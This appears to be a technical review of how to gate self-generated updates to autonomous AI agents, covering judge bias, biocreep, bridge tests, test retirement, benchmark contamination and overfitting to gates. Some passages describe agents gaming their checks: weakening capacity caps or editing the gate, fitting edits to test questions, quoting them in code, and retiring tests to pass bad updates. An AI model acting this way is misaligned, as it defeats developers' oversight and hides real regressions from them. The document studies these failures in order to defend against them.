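Adding tasks reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased evaluator. If an AI judge scores the candidate higher because its answers are longer, a larger test only measures that biased score more precisely. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes checking the judge separately for every candidate, because each update may change the agent's style in a new way.

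The check uses a more trusted evaluator, such as a program or a panel of people who don't know which version they are marking. On a separate sample, both evaluators score the incumbent and the candidate. The average amount by which the judge overstates the candidate's gain is an estimate of its bias. The gate then accepts the candidate only if

measured gain − allowance for random error − highest plausible bias ≥ required gain

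For protected metrics, the right-hand side is minus the margin. The framework also divides a 5% error budget among all the metrics and all future candidates. Candidate j's share is proportional to 1/j², so the total stays within 5% however many candidates the agent proposes.

In a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each campaign had ten candidates, and each candidate was equally likely to be 25 points better than the incumbent or 10 points worse. The judge added 25 points to every candidate's gain, so the harmful ones appeared to be 15 points better. Without the bias check, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns would be expected to have no harmful candidates by chance. With the check, the gate accepted no harmful candidates. When the judge added only 10 points, the harmful candidates appeared to make no gain, so the gate accepted none of them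 with or without the check.

The check depends on a representative sample. In another simulation, the judge overstated gains by 25 points in the main test but by only 5 points in the sample used to check the judge. The gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns.

It also needs a lot of data. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates. The paper also calculates how many observations would reliably pass a candidate that beats the required score by 10 points, in a gate with three metrics:

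| Candidate | Main test | Check of the judge | Total for each metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16,913 | 67,651 | 84,564 |
| 10th | 31,650 | 126,597 | 158,247 |
| 100th | 46,386 | 185,543 | 231,929 |

The earlier formula gives about 60 tasks for the same 10-point gap. The paper's method needs more partly because it assumes the largest possible variation between tasks, whereas the earlier formula uses the share of results that actually differ. The bias check accounts for more of the difference. Without it, the paper's method would need about 4,200 observations for the first candidate.

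Few developers could do this for an agent whose tasks take minutes or hours. If people served as the trusted evaluator and spent one minute on each comparison, checking the judge for one metric and one candidate would take over 1,100 hours. A program that checks results directly takes much less work, because it can serve as the trusted evaluator and so needs no bias check. When a metric requires a judge, developers can run the full test only on the few candidates that pass quicker tests, and use methods that account for the actual variation.

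### Limiting what a candidate can become

A gate can also fail because the agent becomes flexible enough to fit its tests, for example by storing the answers in memory. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a gate based on validation scores must therefore also cap the candidate's capacity.

Capacity here is the largest number of yes-or-no examples for which a family of programs can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose each program in a family outputs yes for numbers above its own cut-off and no for the rest. The family can produce either answer for a single number, but no program in it can output yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger, so its capacity is 1. A family with a capacity of 1,000 could fit some set of 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the answers were random.

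Their gate accepts a candidate only if it meets both conditions:

- its error rate on the validation tasks is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2e + τ;
- it belongs to a family of programs, fixed before anyone looks at the validation results, with a capacity of at most K.

Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and e is the largest error that any measured score in the family is likely to have. The gate needs 2e because the incumbent may have been unlucky by e and the candidate lucky by e. Every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ, with high probability. For n validation tasks, e is roughly proportional to

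√(K / n)

so doubling the capacity takes about twice as many tasks for the same precision. If the agent can keep increasing its capacity, no fixed number of tasks is enough. With a cap, developers can reuse the same validation tasks for many candidates, because e already covers every program in the family.

This gate and the rule by Cai and colleagues are both called "Two-Gate", but the latter limits changes on tasks the incumbent already solves. A capacity cap controls the average error rate, so the agent can still get worse at one ability if gains elsewhere outweigh the loss. The result also assumes that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the agent can't edit the gate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent trying to raise its own score may have a reason to weaken the cap.

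Nobody has a good way to measure the capacity of a whole agent, and simple bounds are very loose. Suppose an agent can change only its prompt, which is 100 tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰ such prompts. By a standard calculation, estimating the accuracy of every one to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 217,000 tasks.

Hamm and Zhang need far fewer tasks because they limit what the agent learns from the tests instead of what it can become. The process that proposes changes never sees the tasks or scores, only whether the gate accepted each candidate. Over 50 decisions with at most five acceptances, it can adapt to at most 51⁵, or about 345 million, patterns of acceptance and rejection. Their formula then gives about 5,600 tasks for the same precision on one metric. Developers can reuse those tasks for up to 50 decisions but must replace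 them after the fifth acceptance.

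## Keeping the baseline and the tests valid over many versions

A gate that tolerates a small loss in each new version can permit a large loss over time. Suppose document search is a protected metric with a margin of 1 point, the first version scores 80, and the gate compares each candidate with the incumbent. If every accepted version loses a point, the thirtieth new version scores 50, even though each loss was within the margin. If the gate instead compares every candidate with the first version, it accepts a candidate that scores 79 and rejects one that scores 78.

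For a margin ε and T accepted versions, the two guarantees are

compared with the predecessor: s(T) ≥ s(0) − Tε

compared with a fixed reference version: s(T) ≥ s(0) − ε

Statistical tests slow this drift but don't stop it. The earlier non-inferiority test, with 1,550 tasks and a 2-point margin, passed about a third of candidates that were truly 1 point worse. An agent that kept proposing such candidates would get thirty accepted after about ninety attempts and lose the same 30 points.

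### Biocreep

Drug researchers call this drift *biocreep*. One trial may show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another that drug C is not much worse than drug B, without anyone comparing C with A. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin partly on the original drug's results against a placebo, which serve as a fixed reference.

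The margins researchers choose often give weak protection even in a single trial. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated 174 real trials under several assumptions about how good new treatments are. When they assumed that 69% of treatments entering such trials were worse than the standard treatment, one that passed the median trial still had a 56% chance of being worse. The 56% figure depends on that assumption, and "worse" includes differences too small to matter.

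Biocreep can occur even if every update brings a real improvement. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied software that makes a diagnosis and receives regular updates. They scored it on sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update had to improve one score and could lower the other by up to 5 points. In one simulation, each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two scores swapped roles every time:

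| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After update 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| After update 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| After update 3 | −3.75 | 0 |
| After update 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Each update meets the rule when compared with the version before it, but after two updates the software is worse at both tasks than it was at the start. Thirty such updates would lower both scores by almost 19 points. A self-modifying agent could decline in the same way if it traded search ability for coding ability in one version and did the reverse in the next. Comparing each update with the starting version would prevent this by rejecting update 2, which improves on neither of the original scores.

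A fixed reference protects only the level at which the agent started. If document search has risen from 80 to 90, a gate that compares new versions with the first one will let it fall back to 79. Feng and colleagues simulated this too, with proposed updates that improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better for ten rounds at a time. Comparing with the first version performed about as badly as approving everything. Comparing with the latest approved version worked well here and gave the best average performance of the policies they tried.

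Their solution is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure, so they need no correction for the number of comparisons. In the simulation with alternating losses, this prevented biocreep. The method suits diagnostic software because an old model can process new patients' data with little computation, but an old agent would have to attempt every task again, which may take hours. Keeping one reference version and replacing it occasionally takes less computation.

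### Changing the reference version

Developers may reasonably replace a reference to protect an improvement, or because the old version depends on a model that is about to be withdrawn. But if they adopt the latest version as the new reference each time, they are back to comparing every candidate with its predecessor.

Evidence-Governed Evolution, the framework with targets, protected metrics and mandatory checks, requires a *bridge test* for each replacement. The proposed reference and the old one attempt the same fresh tasks, and the new one may be worse on a protected metric by no more than a tolerance ρ, fixed in advance. Suppose the developers have replaced the original reference A₀ with A₁, then A₂, then A₃. The difference between any later version A and the original is

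s(A) − s(A₀) = [s(A) − s(A₃)] + [s(A₃) − s(A₂)] + [s(A₂) − s(A₁)] + [s(A₁) − s(A₀)]

The gate limits the loss in the first bracket to the margin, and the bridge tests limit the loss in each of the others. With a margin of 1 point and a tolerance of 0.5 for each change, the total loss is at most

1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 points

Only changes of reference add to the limit, so it doesn't depend on how many versions the agent has gone through. Without bridge tests, each new reference could be a full point below the last, and the limit after three changes would be 4 points.

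If the new reference is no better than the old one, it needs about 25,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing a test with a tolerance of 0.5 points, by the earlier formula with 10% of results differing between versions. If it is truly 3 points better, about 500 tasks are enough. Changing the reference after a clear improvement therefore takes far fewer tasks, and that is also when there is most to protect.

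*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* attaches two conditions to this theorem. The bridge tests have to share one error budget with all the candidate tests, so that the chance of any wrong decision stays within the overall limit. The metric and the mix of tasks also have to stay the same throughout, because a loss of half a point on one test can't be added to a loss of half a point on another. Similarly, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the standard methods against biocreep in medical software control the error rate only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

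### Comparing with the best score so far

Another way to protect improvements is to compare each new version with the highest score that any earlier version achieved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, do this in a system for monitoring self-improvement. They count a regression when quality falls below

(best quality so far) − δ

where δ is the smallest fall that matters. If the scores were exact, this would preserve every gain to within δ.

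The winner's curse applies here too, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose an agent's true score stays at 80, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. After 30 tests, its highest score will be about 86 on average. If the gate requires a new version to match that record, an equally good version has only a 1 in 31 chance of passing, since each of the 31 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The requirement also gets harder to meet as tests accumulate, even though the agent hasn't improved.

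SAHOO allows for noise by dividing the gap by the standard deviation of past scores. The unchanged agent in this example would still appear to be two standard deviations below its best, so the problem remains. Sahoo and colleagues had a small model revise its work on 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each, and counted 170 regressions. They attribute 117 of these to one task on which the results swung between high and low. That number is hard to reconcile with the limit of 20 cycles per task, but such a task would raise repeated alarms because, after one high result, every low one counts as a regression.

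Developers can avoid the problem by rerunning the best version alongside the candidate. If the best version scored 86 by luck, its new score will probably be closer to 80, and the comparison will be fair.

### Adding and retiring tests

A reliable baseline is of little use if the tests no longer match what the agent should do. New tests often come from failures in use. An Anthropic training course recommends that the responsible team write a test for every incident an agent causes and keep the test in the regression suite. The course also suggests measuring how long this takes and comparing how many regressions the suite catches with how many reach users.

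The course describes a coding agent at an insurance company whose instructions include a line telling it not to log a certain program's full responses, because these may contain personal data. Someone later shortens the instructions and removes the line, which seems safe because another safeguard already keeps fields marked as personal out of the logs. The suite runs automatically after the edit, and the agent now logs a whole response, including an unmarked free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. The check for marked fields passes, but a second check for full responses fails, so the team restores the line. The tests run from a copy outside the agent's working folder, so the agent can't read or change them.

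Some tests eventually have to go. If a shop extends its refund period from 14 to 30 days, a test that expects the agent to refuse a refund on day 20 will reject every correct version. A recorded answer may also have been wrong from the start. Yi and colleagues, whose system writes tests from an agent's past runs, allow a test to be retired in two cases:

- An accepted update deliberately changes the behaviour that the test requires. A new test for the new behaviour must replace the old one in the same step.
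- The candidate's answer contradicts the test but matches a separately verified correct answer.

To study the second case, they recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as correct, then proposed the right fix for each. Retirement reduced the share of fixes that the tests blocked from 31% to 8%, while the share of harmful edits that the system missed rose only from 11% to 12%. The method relies on a reference answer, so it can't help if that answer is wrong too.

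When a single failure blocks an update, a faulty test can block a harmless one. When Yi and colleagues reversed the verdicts of 10% of the tests, the share of harmless edits that the system blocked rose from 8% to 27%. They also look for pairs of tests that contradict each other. If one test is critical and the other is a warning, the critical test takes priority. Otherwise, the test validated on the more recent version does. If neither rule settles the conflict, the system suspends both tests until a person decides.

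A bad update can also pass easily if the test it would fail is retired. The process that proposes updates should therefore not be able to retire tests, and developers should be able to find out why each test was retired. Yi and colleagues record, for every test, the run it came from, the last version that passed it and whether it is still active. They also store each accepted version with the tests it passed.

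### Refreshing the suite

The way people use an agent changes, so a suite written at the start gradually covers less of what the agent does. Yi and colleagues' system rewrites its tests every 50 rounds, after all edits in progress are finished. It writes new tests only from runs of the accepted version, and that version must pass each new test before the test joins the suite. On one benchmark, this check rejected about 6.6% of proposed tests.

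Their earlier figures for coverage and loss came from a comparison of these refresh schedules over 1,000 rounds:

| Changes to the suite | Old tasks covered | Loss on old tasks (points) | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 10.6 | 11.2% |
| Add tests but never remove any | 81% | 8.5 | 12.6% |
| Rewrite every 10 rounds | 83% | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Rewrite every 50 rounds | 86% | 7.3 | 14.0% |
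| Rewrite after every update | 89% | 6.9 | 23.5% |

Keeping the suite up to date clearly helped, but rewriting it after every update was again slow and added little protection. Oddly, the 10-round schedule cost less than the 50-round one despite more frequent rewriting, so the table is weak evidence for any particular interval.

A refresh can also remove tests that the agent still needs. With the 50-round schedule, 78% of the kinds of behaviour that had a test at the start still had one at the end. When the system carried its critical tests over from one refresh to the next, the share rose to 91% and running time rose by 0.6 percentage points. The measured loss on old tasks fell only from 7.3 to 7.1 points, but the difference in coverage could matter more over a longer period. If coverage kept shrinking at the same rate for five times as long, 0.91⁵ = 62% of the original kinds of behaviour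 would still have a test with the carry-over, compared with 0.78⁵ = 29% without it.

Requiring the current version to pass every new test keeps out many faulty tests, but it also excludes valid tests of any ability the agent has already lost. New tests then cover only what the agent can still do, so the loss can remain unnoticed. Developers can detect such losses with a separate, fixed set of old tasks, which is how Yi and colleagues measured the losses in the table.

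### Handling flaky tests

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although the agent hasn't changed. The cause may be something outside the test, such as a website that is temporarily unavailable. Developers should repair or remove such tests, because their failures aren't evidence about the agent. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI excludes 16 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some, for example, need internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating. It estimates that leaving out the 16 tasks would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

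If the agent itself is inconsistent, removing the test would hide a real weakness. It is also a mistake to rerun only the failures and accept any pass. An agent whose success rate on a task falls from 98% to 50% would still pass within three attempts 87.5% of the time, so this rule would usually miss the loss.

A better rule fixes the number of attempts in advance and sets a minimum number of passes. If the agent has to succeed in at least 8 of 10 attempts, a version with a 98% success rate passes more than 99.9% of the time, and one with a 50% success rate passes only 5.5% of the time. Ten attempts at every task would be expensive, so developers can reserve this rule for important tasks and those that fail at first. If they retest only failures, they should use ten new attempts and exclude the original failure, which would otherwise count twice.

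### When a test wears out

A test is *saturated* when the best systems all score too high for the results to distinguish them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy questions lose their value first, so a test has fewer useful questions as it ages. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found that a benchmark's age and size strongly predicted saturation, while keeping the questions private made little difference.

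Regression tests are supposed to have pass rates near 100%, so saturation might seem harmless there. But an agent can lose a good deal of ability and still pass easy tests. A simple model from educational testing gives the chance of passing as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a is the agent's ability and b is the difficulty of the task. Suppose an update lowers the agent's ability from 6 to 5. On a task of difficulty 0, its pass rate falls from 99.8% to 99.3%, which almost no suite would detect. On a task of difficulty 5, it falls from 73% to 50%. Developers therefore need some hard tasks for each protected ability, and have to add harder ones as the agent improves.

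SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports behind many of the results on coding agents, wore out in other ways as well. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly of two kinds:

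- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One report described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

These 138 tasks were unusually hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably below 59.4%. But the 82 tasks affected are still 16% of the benchmark. If no solution based only on the bug report could pass them, a perfect agent would score at most about 84%.

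A model can still pass a faulty task if it was trained on the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the bug report didn't specify, and correctly identified the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks, which shows that they had been trained on at least part of the benchmark.

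Leaked answers can hide a lost capability when developers compare two versions of an agent that use the same model, even if they help both versions equally. For example, if an update breaks the agent's search tool, the agent may still fix a bug whose solution the model has memorized.

Replacing a worn-out benchmark only helps for a while. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because It has longer and more realistic tasks. The Decoder later reported that the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI had found about 30% of the tasks to be broken. In one, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI didn't name a replacement for SWE-Bench Pro.

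OpenAI recommends writing new tests privately and protecting published ones with passwords and *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that let companies find the tests in their training data and remove them. Developers of a self-modifying agent also need to check its memory and skill files for saved answers.

### Changing a test without losing the comparison

Scores from different versions of a test can't be compared. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave models a better harness and larger token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and their scores rose considerably. Anyone who compared the new scores with old ones would have mistaken better test conditions for a better model. Epoch AI labelled the new set-up version 2.0.0, retested the most important models, and now by default shows only results from that version onwards. Small changes that shouldn't affect scores, such as a software update, get numbers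 like 2.0.1.

For an acceptance gate, the safest method is to run the old and new versions of the agent on both tests before the new test takes over. Here is an invented example for document search:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 80 | 60 |
| Incumbent | 84 | 65 |
| Candidate | 77 | 68 |

On the new test, the candidate beats the incumbent by 3 points. On the old test, it is 7 points worse than the incumbent and 3 points worse than the reference, so a gate with a 1-point margin should reject it. The developers would have missed the loss if they had run only the new test. They also couldn't have converted new-test scores into old-test scores, because the gap between the two tests is 20 points for the reference and 9 for the candidate.

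The developers should then look at the old tasks that the candidate fails. If these tasks all require behaviour that they have deliberately changed, they can retire the tasks and compare the remaining scores. Otherwise the loss is real. Once a candidate passes on both tests, the new test can replace the old one, with the reference version's score of 60 as its starting point. The limit from the bridge-test theorem also starts again, because losses on the two tests can't be added. Keeping some of the old tasks in the suite helps detect later losses that the new test doesn't cover.

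Developers can compare a new version with an old reference version only if the old one still runs, so they need to save the complete harness, the exact model version and the tools for each reference. If a company is about to withdraw a model that a reference uses, developers should run the comparison first.

### Choosing which tests to run

A suite that gains a test after every incident eventually becomes too large to run for every candidate. One solution is to run the full suite on a regular schedule and otherwise run only the tests most closely related to each edit, as Yi and colleagues do with an edited skill. If an update merges two skills, the result has to pass the tests of both, and if it deletes a skill, the rest of the library has to pass that skill's tests. They can also save time by refreshing tests selectively. With 400 skills, rewriting every skill's tests added 27.6% to the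 running time, while rewriting tests only for skills with new records added 15.6%.

Running only the tests related to an edit can miss damage elsewhere. In 180 trials, Yi and colleagues edited two skills that shared a piece of code. When they ran only each skill's own tests, both skills still worked afterwards in 71.2% of the trials. Adding a test of the shared code raised this to 81.6% and increased running time by 2.3%. An edit to something every task uses, such as the main prompt, has no small set of related tests, so it needs the full suite.

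Suppose a full suite has 500 tests, and the developers run 50 for each candidate and all 500 for every tenth. Ten candidates then take about 1,000 test runs instead of 5,000, but a loss outside the selected tests can remain through nine accepted versions before a full run detects it. To find the update responsible, the developers can run the failed tests on a version halfway between the current one and the last one known to pass them, then keep halving the range. With ten versions, this takes at most four steps if the loss persisted once it appeared. Tests for failures that users shouldn't face even briefly, such as deleting files without permission, belong among the 50 that run every time.

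## What the rule costs and where it fails

Running the tests takes time, and a gate that blocks losses also blocks some improvements. How many it blocks depends on how well its tests predict results on new tasks.

### Fewer harmful updates, more missed improvements

Lin and colleagues used their simulated trading tasks to compare two rules for accepting updates to an agent's written skills. Open acceptance set no performance requirements. Safeguarded acceptance required a candidate to improve on the current skills and limited how much worse it could do on earlier cases. After each decision, they tested both the candidate and the current skills on unseen episodes to check whether the decision had been right.

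| | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the available gain captured | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between the gate's tests and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, but the agent then missed an improvement in 16.5% of decisions. The gate's test results agreed with results on the unseen episodes only about 56% of the time under both rules. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards helped mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by identifying better ones.

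The other figures mostly support this. With safeguards, the share of opportunities at which the agent saved an update fell by 61 percentage points. Discarding three fifths of updates at random would have reduced harmful updates, as a share of all decisions, by at least as much. But the safeguards also tripled the share of accepted updates that helped, which random rejection wouldn't have done. Perhaps the requirement for a gain removed many updates that made no difference either way.

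Agents with safeguards accepted fewer updates but still scored 1.42 points higher than agents without them on episodes with a changed format or different opponents, and 0.37 points higher on familiar kinds of episode. They also lost 0.30 points less on old markets. The larger gain on unfamiliar episodes suggests that many of the rejected updates suited only the episodes that had prompted them. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because they have no error margins and a second summary of the experiment gives a smaller fall in harmful updates (3.3 points instead of 6.2).

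A gate can also protect a rule that no longer works. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, the market changed after the agent had learned how to trade in it. SkillBoost, one of the methods for rewriting skills, tested new instructions on three earlier tasks and one from the changed market:

| Candidate | Average change on earlier tasks | Change on the new task | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
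| 1 | −0.7 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | −2.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 |
| 3 | +5.3 | −8.9 | +1.7 |

SkillBoost accepts a candidate only if it does worse on fewer than a quarter of the test tasks. With four tasks, one is exactly a quarter, so SkillBoost rejected all three of these candidates, each of which did worse on one task. A rule based on the average score would have chosen candidate 3, the worst of the three for the new market. Developers can't tell from the scores alone whether the earlier tasks still matter, so they have to decide that themselves and retire the tests for behaviour they no longer want.

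### Why progress stalls

Cai and colleagues prove that performance has a ceiling under their Two-Gate rule, which requires gains on failed tasks to outweigh the largest permitted loss on solved ones. Suppose an agent solves 960 of 1,000 tasks and the permitted loss is 5%, or 48 of the solved tasks. The agent failed only 40 tasks, so the rule would reject even a candidate that repaired all 40 and broke nothing.

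In general, the rule can accept a candidate only while

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − e

where J is the incumbent's average result, Z its failure rate, δ the permitted change on solved tasks, and e an allowance for measurement error. For tasks with a pass-or-fail result, J = 1 − Z. With δ = 0.05, the ceiling is then a pass rate of 95.2% if the measurements are exact, and 92.4% if e is 0.03.

Their alternative, the Measured-margin rule, subtracts the loss measured for each candidate instead of the full allowance. In the example, it could accept a candidate that repaired 20 tasks and broke none, as long as the measurements were precise enough. That precision requires more test runs as the agent improves. In the test design that Cai and colleagues analyse, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score roughly quadruples every sample size. They also prove that the number of runs must grow under any rule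 that rarely accepts a worse candidate. The minimum they prove is only four runs for an agent with a 40% failure rate and a gap of one point, which is too low to show how many runs are actually needed.

When an agent stops improving, either it no longer produces good candidates or the gate rejects them. Developers can find out which by retesting a sample of rejected candidates on fresh tasks. Cai and colleagues did this with an agent that solves data-science programming problems. The agent produced 288 candidates using three methods, and the gate, which had 48 tasks for each decision, accepted two. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the gate's target, depending on the method.

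Those percentages probably overstate the number of missed improvements. The target allowed results on solved tasks to change by as much as 50 points on average, so a candidate could meet it and still be worse overall. But the gate did miss at least one real improvement. That candidate's repairs appeared to add 14.6 points to the overall score in the original test, but with so few tasks, the lower end of the estimate was 3.8 points, below the required 5. Further runs confirmed that the candidate improved the agent's score on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points.

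### Improvements on the far side of a worse version

Some improvements require two changes, each of which does harm without the other. Suppose an agent writes its plans as ordinary text, and it would do better with plans in a fixed format and a new program to read them. These pass rates are invented:

| Version | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Current agent | 60% |
| New plan format only | 45% |
| New reading program only | 52% |
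| Both changes | 72% |

The gate rejects either change on its own, so an agent that always starts from the incumbent and proposes one narrow edit at a time will never reach 72%. Accepting an improvement can also prevent later ones. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which an agent makes one successful update and then cannot produce another that qualifies.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that the version with the best score is often a poor one to build on. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of self-modifying agents with their descendants, the versions later derived from them. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use a version's own score to guide which one to modify next, but those scores had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the best result among the version's descendants. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth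 of the variation. Noise may explain some of the weakness, since each score was based on a limited number of tasks.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of a version and all its descendants:

estimated potential = tasks passed by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family

Suppose version P passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 28 of 80, while version Q passes 9 of 20 and its descendants pass 51 of 80. P scores higher on its own, 60% against 45%. But Q and its descendants have together passed 60 of 100 tasks, while P and its descendants have passed only 40, so the system is more likely to modify Q next. Because the choice is partly random, less-tested versions also have a chance of being picked.

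The pooled estimates correlated with the best descendant's result at 0.51 to 0.87 after the researchers removed that descendant's branch. Some advantage over a version's own score was unsurprising, because the pooled estimate uses results from relatives. It also doesn't help with a new version, which has no descendants yet.

With 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

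### Recovering blocked improvements

Developers can let an agent explore worse versions without giving them to users. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps all its versions available for modification and chooses the final agent separately at the end. A gate can work the same way if developers keep rejected versions in an archive. In the planning example, the version that scores 45% would go into the archive, where the agent could add the new reading program. The resulting version, which scores 72%, would then go through the full gate. Users would move straight from the 60% version to the 72% one.

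An archive takes computing time because many branches never produce an improvement. It also produces more candidates, so the gate's error budget has to account for more chances that a bad one passes by luck. Wang and colleagues optimised a single overall score, so their experiments don't show how well an archive works with several protected metrics.

Repairing a failed candidate often wastes less work than rejecting it. In six settings tested by Yi and colleagues, about 17% of proposed skill edits went to repair, and three quarters of those eventually passed. In their main setting, removing the repair step raised the share of proposals finally rejected from 14% to 29%. The repaired skills also passed 86% to 90% of tests on related behaviour that were not used during repair, so the repairs did more than satisfy the tests that had failed.

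Splitting a candidate can help when it contains several changes. Candidate A in the earlier comparison of rules gained six points on coding and lost four on retrieval. If it combined a better editing tool with a shorter limit on retrieved passages, the gate could test each change separately, accept the tool and reject the limit. But if the shorter passages also improved coding, by leaving more room for code, splitting would not remove the conflict, and the developers would have to accept the loss on retrieval or give up that gain on coding. Splitting does harm when two changes depend on each other, as the new plan format and the program that reads it do, so those should go through the gate together.

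### Changes that pass alone and fail together

The published Self-Harness algorithm doesn't retest merged edits. This caused no visible harm in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who report that no harness it adopted did worse on either set of tasks, but other agents have regressed.

Yi and colleagues ran trials in which two edited skills shared code. With separate tests alone, both skills ended up broken in 8.9% of trials. Adding a joint test of the shared code reduced this to 3.1%. Handling the edits in order, and undoing the second if it failed the first skill's tests, reduced it only to 5.9%.

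Yi and colleagues also tried joint tests on skills that shared other things, and on larger groups:

| What the edited skills shared | Failures caught by the joint test that separate tests missed |
|---|---|
| Code (two skills) | 71% |
| A tool's input format (two skills) | 68% |
| Rules for choosing which skill to use (two skills) | 64% |
| Memory (two skills) | 53% |
| A mixture (three skills) | 58% |
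| A mixture (five skills) | 52% |

Memory was the hardest of the two-skill cases because some failures occurred only when one skill wrote to memory before the other read from it, and the fixed tests didn't cover every order. The 71% figure for shared code overstates how effective the joint test was, since the share of trials with at least one broken skill fell by only about a third, from 28.8% to 18.4%.

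Five edits can form 26 combinations of two or more, but developers need to run the full suite only on the version they intend to deploy. If that version fails, they can remove edits until it passes.

### Losses that the tests can't detect

A gate offers no protection to an ability that its tests already score as absent. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how far this can go. Take an agent that can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the time limit, so that it scores zero. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another:

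| Updates so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved within the limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks solved with unlimited time | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The measured score rises with every update while the agent loses half of what it could do. No test result gets worse, because the tasks it loses had already counted as failures. Even a gate that protected every task separately would accept all five updates. The example is extreme, but it supports Moser and colleagues' recommendation to repeat the tests from time to time with a much longer limit.

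Tests that start from a clean copy of the agent's surroundings can miss effects that build up over several actions, and they are unreliable for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Yi and colleagues measured their system's accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if the system catches most harmful edits and rejects few harmless ones. The score was 0.90 in their main test, 0.74 for effects that build up and 0.61 for irreversible actions. An agent that can take irreversible actions also needs checks while it is running, because the email will already have been sent by the time a later test fails.

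### Candidates fitted to the gate

The more an agent learns about the gate's tests, the more its edits can fit those tests without helping on other tasks. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) measures this in agents that answer questions about videos and rewrite their own harnesses. When the process that proposed changes couldn't see the questions, the new harnesses averaged 2.0 points higher on the tasks used to select them than on held-out tasks. The gap was 3.2 points with the richest feedback, while harnesses written by people had no such gap.

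The share of a candidate's lead that carried over to held-out tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.30. A candidate 10 points ahead in the gate's tests would therefore be about 5 points ahead on held-out tasks at the higher share and 3 at the lower. Proposers that saw the questions also quoted them in their code more often than expected by chance. But quoting was most common with a middle level of feedback rather than the richest, so it can't explain the whole gap.

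Proposing more candidates can make the problem worse. When Lin and colleagues gave their trading agent four candidates to choose from instead of one, its score rose by 0.19 points on familiar kinds of episode and fell by 1.46 on unfamiliar ones. The larger pool contained better candidates, but the gate's choice fell further short of the best one.

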